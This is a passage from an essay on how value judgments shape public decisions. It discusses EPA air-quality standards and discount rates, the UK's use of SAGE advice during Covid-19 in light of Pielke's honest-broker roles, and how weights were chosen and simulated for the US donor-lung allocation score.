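The law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) thought much of the outrage was misplaced. In an advisory also published on Mondaq as *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math*, the firm pointed out that presidents introduced cost-benefit analysis by executive order, while Congress wrote the Clean Air Act and told the EPA which factors to consider. It suggested that Congress avoided weighing costs against a dollar value for health because Americans recoil from putting a price on life.

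The Supreme Court confirmed in *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001) that the Clean Air Act does not let the EPA consider cost when it sets national air-quality standards. In 1997 the EPA had set its first limits on fine particles and a stricter one on ozone. Truckers and other industries sued, arguing that the agency should have considered what the limits would cost. The Act says that the standards must be "requisite to protect the public health" with "an adequate margin of safety", and Justice Scalia wrote for the Court that this text "unambiguously bars cost considerations". States may still consider cost when they decide how to meet a standard, for example when choosing which factories must cut emissions the most.

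Congress had thus made a value choice openly, in a statute that elected members voted for and could amend. This comes much closer to public endorsement than a circular does, and it lasts longer. *EPA says it will stop calculating healthcare savings* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that the Trump administration asked a court to strike down the 2024 particle limit, arguing that the EPA had skipped steps Congress required. *EPA Air Standards and Public Health Risks* (Jones, 2026), relying on a tracker kept at Harvard, reports that a federal appeals court upheld the limit in June 2026. The EPA had never been allowed to count money values when setting that limit, so dropping them could not affect it, and the $46 billion in the press release was there to persuade the public.

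The statute leaves the EPA administrator to decide how much risk is too much. If there is no safe level of fine particles, only a limit of zero protects everyone, and under the Court's reading the administrator cannot use cost to justify a higher one. Justice Breyer, who agreed with the result, wrote that the Act does not require the agency to eliminate every risk. In 2020, under President Trump, the EPA kept the limit at 12. In 2024, under President Biden, it chose 9, working from the same 2019 review of the science and a supplement to it. The new studies account for some of the change, but the 2024 rule describes the level as the administrator's "judgment" about which evidence deserved the most weight. Livermore says that the law treats this as a scientific question when "it's just not a scientific question", and that scientists who have to answer it will produce gobbledygook. Congress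 was clear that cost should not count, but it left the acceptable level of risk to an official who has reason to present that choice as science.

### Who should set the numbers

The case for letting officials set the rates and values is that they work in the open. Anyone can look up the discount rate, disagree with it and redo the calculation, which nobody could do with an official's private judgment. A common rate also stops the staff writing each rule from choosing the rate that favours it. The public can comment on proposed rules, and judges can overturn a rule if the agency has ignored serious objections. OMB changed its rate after comments in 2023, and the EPA dropped the senior death discount after people complained.

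Still, the people who comment on a discount rate are mostly economists, trade associations and think tanks. A woman whose town will flood in 2090 can't comment, and even if she could read the circular, she probably wouldn't see "2 percent" as a decision about how much her interests count. Openness also depends on officials choosing it. OMB took comments on the 2023 circular, but the president revoked it with a sentence in an order about something else. The EPA announced its change on health benefits in a final rule, after the comment period had closed. Jon Cannon, once the EPA's top lawyer, says in the roundtable with his colleagues that policymakers like to claim the science dictated their decisions, which lets them escape responsibility for a judgment. Claiming that the science is too uncertain can serve the same purpose.

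Publication lets specialists find the value choices, which is valuable, but it does not amount to public endorsement. Agencies could improve on it with little effort by reporting the point at which the answer changes. Suppose a rule costs $20 million now and prevents $1 billion of damage 100 years from now. Its benefits exceed its costs only at discount rates below about 4%. Few people have a view on whether 4% is the right discount rate, but most could discuss whether to spend $20 million today to spare their great-grandchildren a loss of $1 billion.

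Congress could also set the numbers itself, as it has for one kind of project. Since 1974 a statute has fixed the formula for the discount rate on federal water projects such as dams and canals. The formula ties the rate to the yield on government bonds and limits how far it can move in a year, and a president cannot change it by reissuing a circular.

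## Scientific advice in the United Kingdom's Covid-19 response and the honest-broker model

In March 2020, British ministers had days to decide whether to close most of the country. Infections were doubling every few days, and nobody was sure how many people already had the virus. The government's rule was that scientists advise and ministers decide. Hardly anyone disputed the rule, but in practice ministers presented their own choices as the scientists' choices, and some scientists guessed at what ministers would accept.

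### Pielke's four roles

In *The Honest Broker* (2007), the American political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. describes four roles that scientists can play in public decisions and compares them to ways of helping a visitor find somewhere to eat. A pure scientist explains only the basics of nutrition. A science arbiter, like a hotel concierge, answers factual questions such as which restaurants are open on Mondays. An issue advocate tries to persuade the visitor to choose a particular restaurant. An honest broker hands over a guide to the restaurants in town and lets the visitor choose by taste and budget.

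Pielke derives the roles from two questions. One is whether experts serve democracy best by joining the contest between interest groups, a view he associates with James Madison, or by giving the public alternatives to choose from. He takes the latter view from the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider, who thought ordinary people could govern only if somebody else worked out the alternatives. The other question is whether knowledge passes from research into policy on its own, or becomes useful only when scientists engage with the people who will use it.

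| | Experts feed a contest between interest groups | Experts help the public choose between alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge finds its own way into policy | Pure scientist | Science arbiter |
| Knowledge becomes useful through engagement with users | Issue advocate | Honest broker |

Pielke thinks all four roles are legitimate. He objects to what he calls stealth issue advocacy, in which someone argues for a policy while claiming only to report the science.

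An adviser's appropriate role depends on the decision. Suppose people in a room hear that a tornado may be heading towards them. They all want to live, and their main decision is whether to go down to the basement, so someone who can read the radar can practically settle the matter. Now suppose the same people must decide whether their state should permit abortion. They could read medical research for a year and still disagree, because they differ about what a fetus is owed and what a woman is entitled to decide. Pielke puts a decision in the tornado class only if people share the relevant values and uncertainty is low. Otherwise, an adviser who gets involved must either narrow the options, as an advocate does, or set them out, as a broker does.

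### SAGE and its remit

The government took most of its scientific advice from the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE). In *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, Hallett (2025), the retired judge who chairs the UK's public inquiry into the pandemic, counted 105 SAGE meetings between January 2020 and February 2022, with contributions from more than 350 scientists. Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, and Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer for England, co-chaired the meetings. Specialist groups reported to SAGE, including SPI-M-O, where modelling teams from several universities compared results.

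The government limited SAGE's advice to scientific matters. An addendum to *SAGE 13 minutes* (2020) distinguishes the scientific experts, who gave evidence and advice, from officials from the Treasury and the prime minister's office, who could attend to listen and provide context. Vallance and Whitty then briefed the prime minister. In Pielke's terms, SAGE was mainly a science arbiter, because it answered questions the government sent it. It usually gave one agreed statement, a format that an official review had recommended after the 2009 swine flu pandemic.

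An arbiter depends on good questions. Vallance told the Inquiry that the government often asked for more detail than the evidence could support, and other advisers complained of vague requests. The scientists also did not always know what the government was trying to achieve. John Edmunds, a modeller at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, said that SPI-M-O was slow to model lockdowns in detail because it "was not clear to me that such radical measures were politically acceptable". He and his colleagues therefore spent less time on them in early March than they should have. Lockdown got less attention because of a guess about what was politically acceptable, although ministers had not ruled it out and the modellers had not decided that it was a bad idea. Ministers had no obvious way of noticing that this guess had affected how the options were framed.

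The best-known modelling came from Neil Ferguson's team at Imperial College London on 16 March. The team compared combinations of isolating the sick, quarantining households, distancing the over-70s, distancing everyone and closing schools. They estimated about 510,000 deaths in Great Britain if nobody did anything, and about 250,000 under a milder package. They wrote that they did "not consider the ethical or economic implications" of the strategies. The disclaimer was proper, but nobody in government had comparable estimates of those implications.

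Advisers were cautious about lockdown at first. Containment had failed by 12 March, but Pym, in *England chief medical officer 'wrong' for not abandoning containment*, reports the Inquiry's finding that the experts did not advise a change because they did not know how widely the virus had spread. Whitty also did not want the UK to be the first country to abandon containment. How far the virus had spread was a factual question that better testing would have answered. Whether to move before other countries was partly a judgment about which mistake would be worse, and medical training does not settle that. According to BBC News, Vallance later said the scientists had been "wrong" to think that measures short of a lockdown could produce a manageable wave.

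### "Following the science"

Between 17 March and 17 April 2020, ministers used some version of the phrase "following the science" at 15 of the government's 30 press conferences. The public could not check what the science was, because the government did not publish SAGE's minutes until 29 May. David King, a former chief scientific adviser, responded by setting up a rival group, Independent SAGE, which gave its advice in public. It also recommended policies of its own, which often made it an issue advocate, though not a stealthy one.

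The phrase "following the science" implied that scientists had a single view and that it determined policy. Vallance told the Inquiry that it "elided the advice with the policy". A submission in defence of SAGE to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) called the phrase unhelpful insofar as it obscured that balancing competing considerations is a job for politicians. Boris Johnson, the prime minister, said he had seen its limits after talking to Whitty on 28 February, before most of those press conferences. Arlene Foster, then First Minister of Northern Ireland, called following the science "something of a comfort blanket for society in general". Alex Thomas, an expert witness on government, thought ministers used the phrase as a shield when decisions were unpopular.

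Pielke worried mainly about scientists who pass off their politics as science. In Britain, politicians passed off their own decisions as science, while scientists stood beside them at the lecterns. Angela McLean, later the chief scientific adviser, pointed out that nobody stood there to represent other kinds of evidence. The scientists took some of the blame. Two men assaulted Whitty in a London park, and police asked the family of his deputy, Jonathan Van-Tam, to consider leaving home after threats to cut their throats. Hallett thinks the phrase "following the science" may have contributed to the abuse.

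### The circuit breaker of autumn 2020

By September, infections were rising again. According to *Written Statement of Boris Johnson* (2023), Johnson held a video meeting at 5.30 p.m. on 20 September on the question "Should the Government intervene now and if so, how?" The guests included Edmunds, who favoured tougher measures, and two Oxford academics, Sunetra Gupta and Carl Heneghan, who were sceptical of them. Anders Tegnell, the epidemiologist behind Sweden's lighter restrictions, also took part.

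SAGE met the next day. In *SAGE 58 minutes* (2020), it reported that infections might be doubling as often as every seven days and gave ministers a shortlist of measures to consider:

- a "circuit breaker", meaning a short lockdown to bring infections back down
- advice to work from home for everyone who could
- a ban on visiting other households indoors
- closing bars, restaurants, gyms and hairdressers
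- moving most university teaching online

Modellers thought that two weeks of strict measures might set the epidemic back by about four weeks if people complied as well as they had in late May. SAGE warned that without action the epidemic would have "catastrophic consequences" for deaths and the health service. It went beyond arbitration by proposing options as well as answering questions, but it fell short of honest brokering because every option on its list was a way of reducing infections. A list for someone deciding whether to reduce infections further would also have included doing nothing and relying on protection for the old and sick, with estimates for each.

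The Treasury, meanwhile, prepared a paper advising Rishi Sunak, the chancellor, to "push back strongly" against a circuit breaker. It described the economic effects in general terms as "severe" and "catastrophic", so ministers were warned of catastrophe whether or not they imposed one. SAGE could point to models, but the Treasury offered no analysis of what would happen to the economy without a circuit breaker, when rising infections might keep customers at home anyway and force a longer lockdown later.

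Clare Lombardelli, the Treasury's chief economic adviser, told the Inquiry that there were too many unknowns for a reliable model, including how people would behave. This is a fair point, but SPI-M-O's modellers faced the same uncertainty about behaviour and still published ranges and scenarios. Ministers also had no joint model of the epidemic and the economy. The Economics Observatory's *How did Treasury policy-makers approach the economic response to Covid-19* describes the Treasury as considerably more opaque than SAGE about its analysis. In October, Johnson wrote on a strategy paper, "Please can I see some SERIOUS economic analysis", and asked what the country achieved by "smashing up the economy" when nobody could tell him how many lockdowns it would need.

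That was a good question, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose every week of lockdown does the same economic damage, and a two-week circuit breaker has some chance, *p*, of making a later four-week lockdown unnecessary. On economic grounds alone, the circuit breaker is worth doing if 4*p* > 2, so if *p* is above 50%. If the country had to repeat it once, it would spend four weeks in lockdown anyway and could at best break even. Then add the deaths avoided if it works, and suppose someone values avoiding those deaths as much as avoiding another four weeks of lockdown. The threshold falls to 25% for one circuit breaker and 50% for two. Epidemiologists and economists together could have estimated *p* and the number of repeats, at least roughly, but it was for politicians to decide how many weeks of lockdown to accept for the lives saved.

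Other harms received even less analysis. Lombardelli said the Treasury had modelled some individual decisions, such as how closing schools would affect parents' ability to work, but that measures lost labour and leaves out lost lessons. In July, officials had estimated how many people might die or fall ill because of delayed treatment and lower incomes, but only for broad scenarios of the epidemic, not for each measure on the September list. SAGE's experts described harms to schooling and mental health mostly in words. Ministers could therefore compare the options by their effect on infections, but not by their effect on children's learning or on cancer patients waiting for scans.

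Johnson chose weaker measures, including a return to working from home and a 10 p.m. closing time for pubs. The public learned of SAGE's shortlist only when the government published the minutes on 12 October. Johnson introduced regional tiers in mid-October, and on 5 November England entered a second national lockdown, which lasted four weeks. Other governments in the UK drew on much the same advice and decided differently, which suggests that science alone did not determine the decisions. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary*, Wales had a two-week "firebreak" from 23 October, while Northern Ireland closed down for four weeks although advisers had said it needed six. Scotland brought in strict local measures early and avoided a nationwide lockdown that autumn.

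The government justified the November lockdown with "reasonable worst-case" scenarios, which show the worst that could realistically happen if nobody took countermeasures. Ministers and much of the press treated these conditional statements ("if nothing changes, deaths could reach this level") as forecasts. When the worst case did not happen, newspapers and some politicians accused the modellers of exaggerating. The IPCC's least-cost pathways were misread in a similar way, but the Covid scientists' reputations suffered within weeks.

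### The Inquiry's findings and the government's response

The Inquiry published its report on political decision-making on 20 November 2025 and summed up the response of all four governments as "too little, too late". It rejected the view that the lockdown of 23 March 2020 was wrong, on the grounds that the advice for it was by then clear and compelling. It found that the lockdown should have come a week earlier, which according to modelling would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by 1 July. It also found that if England had imposed a circuit breaker in late September or early October, the second lockdown might have been shorter or unnecessary.

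Some of these findings are more secure than others. The autumn finding is cautious because nobody can test what a different decision in October would have done. The figure of 23,000 comes from a model, depends on how people would have behaved if ordered to stay at home a week sooner, and counts only Covid deaths. The Inquiry argues that earlier action might have shortened lockdown and so reduced its other harms, but it does not quantify those harms, so its verdict has the same gap that it criticises in the government's analysis. Its reference to an "unacceptable loss of life" without lockdown is a value judgment, though probably one that most people share.

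Hallett concluded that SAGE worked well but that vague objectives limited its usefulness. She recommended that the government publish technical advice on economic and social matters as well as science, as early as possible, and keep a register of experts open to new applicants. She wanted minutes to record how confident the group was and why it was uncertain, and suggested that advisers give decision-makers "a menu of options". Ministers should say they are "informed by the science", though she admits that even this leaves out the other things they must weigh. The Inquiry accepted that ministers may reject scientific advice. According to its summary, reprinted in East Devon Watch's *Covid Inquiry* (2025), the reasons for rejecting it, and the implications, "must be clearly understood". In September 2020 Johnson had heard dissenting scientists and the chancellor's objections, but he lacked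 an account of the consequences of rejecting the circuit breaker.

The UK Government (2026) responded in March and broadly agreed. Its guidance now tells SAGE to publish minutes and papers "as and when appropriate", and officials will refresh the register and explore open calls for experts. It refused to legally require assessments of how decisions affect children's rights, arguing that they might become a mechanical exercise. Its answer to the recommendation to publish advice is weaker than it first seems, because it described what SAGE would publish but made no matching promise for economic advice, which the public had not seen in 2020. It also left the government of the day to decide what to withhold, based on factors including "public opinion", so a minister could keep back advice because it would make a decision unpopular.

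### Does the honest broker survive the British record?

The usual objection to Pielke's model is that whoever draws up the list of options has already framed the decision. The British record strongly supports this. In early March, modellers shaped the options by guessing what was politically acceptable. The health department told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) that the Cabinet Office prepared the options that went to ministers in the autumn. The people doing the analysis also had similar backgrounds. Leon Danon, who took part in SPI-M-O, said that modellers from two London institutions dominated the group, and Scotland's advisory group had no members with direct expertise in health economics or ethics.

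But this objection applies at least as much to the alternatives. A science arbiter who waits for questions also works from somebody's list of options, and is less likely to mention it. Pielke's answer is that brokering suits a committee with varied members better than an individual. Varied members would help, but someone outside the committee should also be able to add an option, as the IPCC's critics want for its maps of pathways. The Inquiry thought advisers would have done better with clearly stated objectives and "red lines", but red lines could make matters worse. Objectives would have helped the modellers decide what to estimate, but a red line against lockdown in early March would have given them an official reason not to model the measure that the country needed three weeks later. Ministers can instead refuse an option after they have seen what it would do.

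Another objection is that ministers want one answer. Van-Tam told the Inquiry that a prime minister who heard a range of opinions would ask the chief advisers whom to believe, and so would rely on one person's view instead of one that many scientists had tested. Ian Young, Northern Ireland's health adviser, said that ministers sometimes looked for certainty. But Mark Woolhouse, a modeller at Edinburgh, argued that reporting a single view gives policymakers too few options and so steers them towards one course of action.

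Van-Tam and Woolhouse are both right, because they are worried about different things. Van-Tam is worried about opinions on facts, such as how fast the virus spreads. A prime minister is badly placed to settle that kind of dispute, and SAGE took at most two days to reach its consensus. Woolhouse is worried about decisions on what to do. SAGE could have given one agreed estimate of the spread, with its confidence, and still set out four policies with their likely effects. Ministers could then have chosen between policies without having to choose between scientists. They didn't always want a single answer, either. Johnson arranged his own meeting of dissenters and asked for economic analysis that he did not get. Instead he got a debate between epidemiologists about whether to intervene, followed by a Treasury paper arguing against it. This made it easy to keep changing his mind, which the Inquiry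 found he did throughout September and October.

The American science-policy scholar Daniel Sarewitz makes a deeper objection in *How science makes environmental controversies worse* (2004). He argues that nature is so complex, and science so varied, that each side in a political dispute can find respectable facts to suit its values. Geneticists, who study how to control a plant's traits, tend to be relaxed about genetically modified crops, while ecologists, who study what happens when organisms spread, tend to worry, though both groups are honest and competent. More research gives both sides more material, and while they argue about the science, they never have to defend their values. If he is right, a better set of policy options would also give them more to argue about. Sarewitz thinks people should first debate their values openly, then use science to pursue the goals they have agreed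 on.

The autumn of 2020 went much as he would predict. Two weeks after the meeting with Johnson, Gupta and two American-based colleagues published the Great Barrington Declaration, which called for people at low risk to live normally while society protected the vulnerable. Other scientists replied in *The Lancet* that this was dangerous and unworkable. Both sides had professors, papers and signatures behind them. They disagreed partly about facts, such as whether a country could shield its old people while the virus spread among everyone else, and partly about how much ordinary life people should give up to protect them.

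Still, research settled part of the dispute. In March 2020 Gupta's team published a model in which, under some assumptions, as many as half the population might already have been infected. By the summer, a large survey had found antibodies in about 6% of adults in England. As Sarewitz would expect, Gupta replied that people could be immune without detectable antibodies, but the claim of widespread infection had become much harder to use as a basis for policy. Other relevant facts were missing. Nobody had credibly estimated how many jobs or how much schooling would be lost with or without a circuit breaker, and each side made the assumption that suited it. Sarewitz's argument fits this dispute less well than it fits those in which every side has its own well-funded science.

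Pielke's advice to settle the values first applies, because there was time to follow it. In March the situation was fairly close to his tornado example, since almost everyone wanted to prevent hospitals from collapsing, though lockdown was a far greater sacrifice than sheltering in a basement. By July infections were low, and the question was how much schooling, income and time with other people to give up to keep them low. In April, Nicola Sturgeon, Scotland's first minister, had offered the public "a grown up conversation" about such decisions, and her government adopted a framework that considered direct harm from Covid, other harm to health, social harm and economic harm. Even in Scotland, the Inquiry found little substantive economic modelling to accompany the framework.

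Westminster had no comparable debate before the second wave. Over the summer, Parliament could have debated whether schools should close before pubs, or how many weeks of restrictions people would accept to keep hospital patients below a given number. A vote on those questions, with the estimates published, would have come much closer to public endorsement than anything that happened in September. SAGE would then have known which outcomes to model, and a prime minister who departed from the plan would have had to explain why.

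## Allocating donor lungs in the United States: surveyed weights and simulated outcomes

In the summer of 2020, American transplant officials asked patients, surgeons and others how much each goal should count in deciding who gets a donor's lungs. Analysts then simulated how different weights would affect patients. Donor lungs are scarce. In 2024, according to *A comprehensive simulation framework for evaluating U.S. lung allocation policies*, 3,710 people joined the waiting list, surgeons transplanted 3,340 lungs from deceased donors, and nearly 1,000 patients were still waiting.

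Under a 1984 law, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) writes the rules for allocating organs, and a federal agency, the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), oversees it. UNOS, the nonprofit that ran the network, wanted a model that would distinguish clinical decisions from ethical ones. The resulting model resembles the formula from decision theory because it separates medical predictions from weights chosen by people.

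### The points system

Before 2023, the network sorted patients into 36 classes by characteristics such as blood type and distance from the donor, and ranked them only within each class. Miller and Alcorn (2021), in *Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs*, a paper for the network's board, give the example of a very sick patient 251 nautical miles from the donor who could not move ahead of a much healthier one 249 miles away. Since 9 March 2023, each patient has had a score out of 100 for each donor, and the highest scorer gets the first offer. The points cover five goals:

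- urgency, up to 25 points, based on how many days the patient would probably live over the next year without a transplant
- survival after transplant, up to 25, based on how many days the patient would probably live in the five years after the operation
- fairness to patients who are hard to match, up to 15, split equally between blood type, height, and antibodies that rule out many donors
- access, with 20 points for patients who joined the list before they turned 18 and 5 for people who once donated an organ themselves
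- distance, up to 10, with the most for patients listed close to the donor hospital

For each item, a scale turns the facts about a patient into a rating from 0 to 100, and the weight is the number of points a rating of 100 earns. Urgency has a weight of 25, so an urgency rating of 40 earns 10 points.

Rosa and Tom are invented adults who score the same on everything except urgency and survival. Rosa is sicker, but Tom would probably live longer with new lungs. Their ratings come from the network's formulas. The table shows both patients' scores under two sets of weights that the network's Lung Transplantation Committee simulated. One set weights urgency and survival equally, and the other gives urgency twice the weight of survival.

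| | Rosa | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Expected days of life in the next year without a transplant | 100 | 200 |
| Urgency rating | 39 | 14 |
| Expected life in the five years after a transplant | 3 years | 4.5 years |
| Survival rating | 60 | 90 |
| Points if urgency and survival each get 25 | 24.8 | 26.0 |
| Points if urgency gets 33.3 and survival 16.7 | 23.0 | 19.7 |

Tom gets the lungs under equal weights, and Rosa gets them if urgency counts double. Rosa moves ahead once urgency gets more than about 27 of the 50 points, so a shift of less than three points from equal weights changes who gets the lungs. Better medical predictions could change the ratings, but the committee would still have to choose which row of the table to use.

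The rating scales also contain value choices. The urgency scale curves steeply upward as death gets closer. The committee argued that losing a day takes a quarter of the remaining chance from someone who can wait four days, but only a hundredth from someone who can wait 100. The scale for survival after transplant is a straight line, because the committee thought every extra day of life was worth the same. Miller and Alcorn present both arguments as ethical, so readers can see which value judgments they might reject.

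They were less clear about patients who are hard to match. A single curve converts the share of donors a patient cannot accept into points, whether the obstacle is blood type, height or antibodies. Miller and Alcorn explain why the committee preferred a steep curve to a straight line, but they also claim that using one curve replaces an ethical conversation with "objective and measurable medical criteria". Measuring the share of incompatible donors does not determine how many points it deserves. Patients with blood type O can accept lungs from only about half of donors, and the steep curve gave them 0.455 of the 5 points available. This is close to a hidden value choice, and it caused problems within months.

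### What the survey asked, and whom

The network first worked out the weights its old rules had implied. In *A revealed preference analysis to develop composite scores approximating lung allocation policy*, Stewart, Wood and colleagues (2021) fitted a points formula to past rankings and found that distance carried 81% of the weight.

To find out what people wanted instead, the network used pairwise comparison, also called the analytic hierarchy process. Respondents compare two goals at a time and rate how much more important one is than the other, on a scale from 1 (equal) to 9 (extreme). Suppose someone says that urgency matters 2 times as much as survival and 4 times as much as a short journey, and that survival matters 3 times as much as a short journey. Each row below compares one goal with all three.

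| | Urgency | Survival | Short journey | Row average | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2.00 | 56% |
| Survival | 1/2 | 1 | 3 | 1.14 | 32% |
| Short journey | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1 | 0.44 | 12% |

Each row's average is a geometric mean, the cube root of the product of its three numbers. Dividing each average by the sum of the averages, 3.58, gives the weights. This person's answers are slightly inconsistent, since 2 times 3 is 6 and they said 4. Averaging reduces the effect of the inconsistency, though a careful interviewer might ask about it.

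*Continuous Distribution of Lungs* (Alcorn 2020) reports that 196 people took part in the exercise. Transplant hospital staff made up 44% and patients 31%, and most of the patient group were transplant recipients or their relatives. Respondents who finished in one sitting took eight minutes on average. They were not chosen to represent anyone else, and Alcorn warned the committee that "this is not a public opinion survey". As with any survey, the answers were evidence about values, not an endorsement of them. Valapour and colleagues write that the weights can reflect the "collective ethos of the lung transplant community", which is a fair description of who took part, but the lungs come from the public at large.

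Hospital staff outnumbered everyone else, so Alcorn also calculated results in which each of six groups counted equally. Equal weighting was a value choice too, and he published both sets of results. The groups differed in ways that suggest their jobs affected their answers. Staff of the organisations that recover organs ranked priority for past living donors first, while every other group ranked it last or second to last. Only hospital staff put urgency first. When the survey asked people to divide weight between urgency and survival alone, the general public gave urgency 36%, whereas the old score had given it 67%.

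Some answers also depended on beliefs about the facts. One respondent strongly favoured the sickest patients because survival predictions cannot account for things like infections after surgery. Another worried that putting survival first would send lungs to younger, healthier candidates. Both answers were partly forecasts, so the committee risked counting some facts twice, as in the flood example.

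The wording causes a further problem, because "urgency matters twice as much as distance" has no definite meaning until someone says how much urgency and how much distance. Alcorn explains that Stewart and colleagues' 81%, for example, compares a patient at the donor's own hospital with one 4,415 nautical miles away, and that the figure would be far lower over more realistic distances. At an October 2020 meeting, summarised in OPTN (2020), the committee discussed "exchange rates" between goals, and questions of that kind would have suited the public better. For example, if their other scores are equal, a teenager who would live out the year without a transplant ties with an adult who would live about 24 days. Many people who gave children a high rating might hesitate at that, and others would not.

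The table compares the survey's answers with the other sets of weights. The committee's own answers, from a second attempt at the same exercise, are in OPTN (2021). The survey column adds up to 98% because of rounding.

| Goal | Implied by the old rules | Survey, six groups counted equally | Committee's own answers | Adopted in 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 7% | 18% | 29% | 25% |
| Survival after transplant | 3% | 19% | 13% | 25% |
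| Hard to match | 5% | 18% | 17% | 15% |
| Children | 4% | 22% | 31% | 20% |
| Past living donors | none | 11% | 4% | 5% |
| Distance | 81% | 10% | 6% | 10% |

The adopted weights follow the survey closely on children and distance. Past living donors got less than half the weight respondents wanted, because very few of them need lungs and the committee did not want to take points from other factors. Urgency and survival got more weight than respondents wanted. Miller and Alcorn write that the community thought each should be about a quarter of the score, but Alcorn's equal-group figures are 18% and 19%.

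### Simulations and trade-off curves

The committee could not tell from the survey how many people would die under a given set of weights. The Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients, which analyses the network's data, therefore ran a program that applies new rules to records of past patients and donors. It tested four sets of weights and then six more. Two of the first four largely copied the committee's own answers, including a 31% weight for children, so the committee's preferences shaped the options before the public saw any results.

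In simulations, the weights that the committee eventually adopted reduced deaths on the waiting list from 435 to 260 and increased the median distance between donor and recipient from 195 to 353 nautical miles. The share of recipients who died within two years of transplant stayed at 23.4%. Counting urgency double reduced waiting-list deaths further, to 231, but raised the share of recipients who died within two years to 23.7%.

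The committee chose equal weights partly because they did best on a combined count of lives saved, covering one year on the list and two years after transplant. On the figures above, it would take roughly 10,700 transplants, about three years' worth, for better survival after transplant to offset the 29 extra waiting-list deaths under equal weights. The advantage therefore depends heavily on how one counts. The count also treats a death on the list and a death 18 months after surgery as equally bad, and ignores the third, fourth and fifth years that the score rewards.

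Ten sets of weights are a small sample of the possible ones. Theodore Papalexopoulos, Dimitris Bertsimas and Nikolaos Trichakis, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), applied machine learning to data from the simulator to estimate outcomes for the rest. They used many simulated runs to model how outcomes respond to the weights, then searched for the weights that do best on one goal for each level of another. This produces trade-off curves like the one on which Denver's eight best bullets lay. The committee could see, for example, how many deaths it could avoid by letting lungs travel further, and at what point allowing even longer distances would prevent few more deaths.

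These curves narrowed the choice considerably. Children's transplant rates varied widely when their weight was below 10%, leveled off at a high rate between 10% and 20%, and hardly rose beyond that, so a weight of 40% would have taken lungs from adults with almost no further benefit to children. Lowering the weight on distance saved the most lives when that weight was high and added the most travel when it was already low. The committee then compared weights of 10%, 15% and 20% for distance. In the simulations, going from 20% to 10% avoided 20 deaths on the waiting list and raised the median distance from 236 to 353 miles. The curves can't show whether that is a good exchange, but anyone who wanted to object could see both figures.

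The committee published its proposal in August 2021 and took comments for two months. Most commenters supported the weights, but some wanted survival after transplant to count for less than urgency because doctors predict it less well. The five-year model correctly picked which of two patients would live longer about 59% of the time (its C-statistic), where guessing gets 50%. The committee kept the weights equal on ethical grounds. It could have added the better reply that when a well-calibrated model cannot tell patients apart, it gives them similar predictions. The survival points then already do less to separate those patients, so cutting the weight would penalise the uncertainty twice.

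The board approved the system in December 2021. The list of goals had a stronger public mandate than the weights. Congress had required special attention to children, and federal regulations require the network to make the best use of organs, avoid futile transplants and promote access. Neither the law nor the regulations assign numerical weights to these goals.

### Blood type O

A year after launch, the transplant rate had risen 16%, from 281 to 327 per 100 patient-years of waiting, and the rate of death or removal from the waiting list for being too sick had fallen 29%, from 24 to 17, according to OPTN's *Lung Transplant Rate Increases by 16 Percent One Year After Continuous Distribution*. The 18-month report found no change in survival six months after transplant. These before-and-after comparisons cannot separate the effect of the new score from that of other changes, such as in the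 number of donors. The simulations had correctly predicted that waiting-list deaths would fall, but wrongly predicted that the transplant rate would fall too.

They were also wrong about blood type O. Type O patients can generally accept only type O lungs, while almost any patient can accept type O lungs. The old rules protected type O patients by offering lungs first to people with the donor's blood type. The new score replaced that preference with 0.455 points for type O patients. Swanner (2023), in *Modify Lung Allocation by Blood Type*, reports that in the first three months type O patients were about half of the waiting list, but their share of transplants fell from 45.8% to 35.4%. The share of type O lungs that went to type O patients fell from 86.3% to 67.5%.

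When the registry's staff looked for the reason, they found that the simulator had let patients receive lungs of any blood type. Type O patients in the simulation did well with transplants that would have harmed real people. The real matching system screened blood types correctly, so nobody received lungs of an incompatible blood type. On 27 September 2023, after a two-week comment period, the network raised the points for type O to the full 5, for type B from 0.24 to 2.24, and for type A from 0.05 to 0.30.

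A factual error in the simulator caused the committee's mistake. In 2021 the committee considered giving blood type more weight but decided against it because the simulations showed type O patients gaining. With the same values and a working simulator, it would very probably have chosen differently. The 2023 change kept the earlier aim of stopping blood type from determining a patient's chances.

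Repairing the error still took value choices. The choice narrowed from 11 scales to four. One of the four would have given more points to types A and B as well as type O, but the committee rejected it because it raised the estimated median distance to 467 nautical miles, against 409 for the scale they chose. That was a judgment about how much travel more equal access is worth. At the meeting that approved the change, some people worried that type O patients would now get too many points. According to OPTN (2023), a member called this "a subjective comment" and said the modelling indicated that the scale was the best choice. But modelling can identify a best scale only after someone has decided how much weight to give travel, waiting-list deaths and equal access, so the member's reply was at least as subjective as the concern.

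The correction also invalidated the claim that using one curve had removed ethical judgment from the points for hard-to-match patients. A patient whose antibodies rule out half of all donors still got about 0.45 points, while a type O patient, who also cannot use half of all donors, now got 5. Patients of every other type compete for type O lungs, which is a good reason to treat the two patients differently, but that reason has to be argued for and does not follow from the share of donors each can accept.

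In the first three months after the change, transplants for type O patients rose 11.6% (OPTN, *Lung Transplants for Blood Type O Increase After Modified Blood Type Rating*), and the median distance reached 417 miles. OPTN (2025) compared two years under the corrected scale with two years under the old rules. Type O patients died on the waiting list significantly less often and got transplants faster under the corrected scale, but transplant rates rose more for the other blood types, leaving type O patients further behind. Whether that counts as success depends on whether fairness means improving each group's chances or making them equal, and further monitoring can't answer that.

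### The emergency change to distance

In October 2025, HRSA reported that organisations placing lungs were skipping the official ranking more often, and that the rise coincided with the new system. The board suspected that longer journeys and long lists of distant hospitals were leading them to skip it. On 20 November 2025, it voted to raise the weight on distance from 10% to 15% and reduce the other weights proportionally. The change took effect on 7 May 2026, according to OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025), and lapses after a year unless the board makes it permanent.

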